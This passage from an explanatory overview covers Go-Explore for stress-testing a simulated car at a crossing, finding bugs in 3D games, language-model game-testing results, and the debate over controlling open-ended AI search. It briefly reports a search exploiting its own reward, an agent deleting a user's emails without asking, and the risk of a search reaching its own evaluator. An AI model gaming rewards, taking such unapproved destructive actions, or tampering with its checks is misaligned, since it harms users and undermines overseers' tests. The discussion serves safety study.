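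This reward is sparse because a good car crashes only after a series of unlikely events, and deceptive because the penalty at each step favours likely ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) therefore tried Go-Explore on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.

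The researchers treated the simulator as a black box, so the program couldn't see or save its state. Each cell consisted of a time step and the rounded action taken at that step, and the program returned to a cell by replaying the actions that led to it. The researchers compared this method with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method, and with deep reinforcement learning using PPO, giving each method 100 iterations.

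| Scenario | Go-Explore | Tree search | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 50 steps, extra reward for getting the car and pedestrian close | Crash found | Crash found | Most likely crash found |
| Medium: 50 steps, no extra reward | Crash found | More likely crash found | No crash found |
| Hard: 100 steps, no extra reward | Crash found | No crash found | No crash found |

Go-Explore performed worst of the three methods in the easy scenario but was the only one to succeed in the hard one. Its advantage therefore depended on the length of the task and the lack of a helpful reward. The backward algorithm then increased the likelihood of every crash the methods had found. The experiment covered a single simple traffic situation, so it provides little evidence about how the methods would compare in city traffic.

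The search can also exploit its own reward. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that stress testing tends to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to repeat the same kinds. The search is rewarded when a pedestrian steps directly in front of a car, but that crash reveals no fault in the car. Adding information about driving to the search produced a wider and more useful range of failures.

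In 2019, Go-Explore's developers suggested a further use for such failures but didn't test it. A search could collect many different simulated catastrophes, which designers could use to train agents to behave more carefully in the real world, particularly while they are still learning. The collection would have the same weakness as a stress test, since an agent can learn little from disasters it couldn't have prevented.

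### Searching for bugs in games

Such searches are useful to game companies because maps change constantly during development and testers have to recheck them each time. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) used the exploration phase of Go-Explore to look for places that players shouldn't be able to reach. The program saved positions at least a metre apart and compared them with the game's navigation mesh, a map of the areas where characters can walk. A position more than three metres from the mesh suggested a bug.

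On a small test map, the search consistently found both bugs the researchers had planted. One let the player climb a boundary wall and fall off the map, and the other let the player enter a solid block. On a map 1.5 kilometres square, the search covered the walkable area in ten hours on one machine. RND and random exploration from the normal starting point made little progress there.

Most of the advantage came from returning to saved positions. Random exploration improved greatly even when the program chose among those positions uniformly at random. An RND agent with the same choice of saved positions made faster progress than random actions at first but ended up behind them.

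The program covered the expected area fastest when it chose positions close to unvisited parts of the mesh, but it discovered far more positions in total when it chose rarely visited ones. Steering a search towards progress, which helps an agent finish a game, may therefore leave more of the game's bugs undiscovered.

The treasure room curse was easy to notice because it raised the score, but many bugs don't raise the score. Testing systems therefore need an oracle, a rule or model that decides whether something has gone wrong. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the Wuji system used four oracles based on 1,349 real bugs, and its tests on two commercial games found three new bugs that the developers confirmed.

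Language models can both play a game and judge whether what happens in it is a bug. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports that its system found four previously unknown bugs in two commercial online games and outperformed human testers. In *GBQA*, Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested language models on 30 small games with 124 known bugs. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of them (48.39%). To find some of the hardest bugs, a model had to detect a contradiction between events far apart in the game.

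### Creativity and control

Open-ended search keeps producing new things instead of working towards one fixed result. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman ask whether people can control it without losing the inventions that make it worthwhile. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, but they may also discover and spread new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may tell each other, but the society may never develop the technology.

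The argument for creative freedom is that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be useful. For many years, for example, researchers were unsure of the potential of deep neural networks. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman also point out that evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet produced people who value art, justice and love. They argue that much of what people value exists because humans don't simply maximise survival and reproduction. Forcing everything a search produces to follow its incentives exactly could prevent similar results.

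The argument for controlling open-ended search is that its designers influence its products only indirectly, as a regulator influences an economy. Attempts to intervene in nature have gone badly wrong, as when an effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", or when cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to solve. But breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman regard the evidence as inconclusive and make few firm recommendations.

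Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) emphasize control more in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They define an open-ended system as one whose products keep becoming less predictable to an observer with fixed knowledge, although the observer could learn to understand them. Suppose the observer estimates the harm from each future product and accepts those whose estimated harm is below a threshold. One product passing this check is little evidence that a later, very different product is safe, so the system needs new checks as long as it keeps changing.

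This argument shows that a safety check can become outdated, but not how often an open-ended system's new outputs are harmful. In one example, an agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. That failure came from limited memory and could happen without any search for novelty, so it is weak evidence about open-ended systems in particular.

Go-Explore avoids part of the conflict between exploring freely and preventing shortcuts because its goal and environment are fixed and it explores before it trains a policy. The search can try anything inside a simulator, and people can be strict about which trajectories the policy learns from. This works only if the search stays inside the simulator, which is harder to guarantee when it writes programs that can reach their own evaluator. It also depends on the policy not changing after people test it, whereas an agent that keeps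 exploring and learning after deployment has no final version to test.
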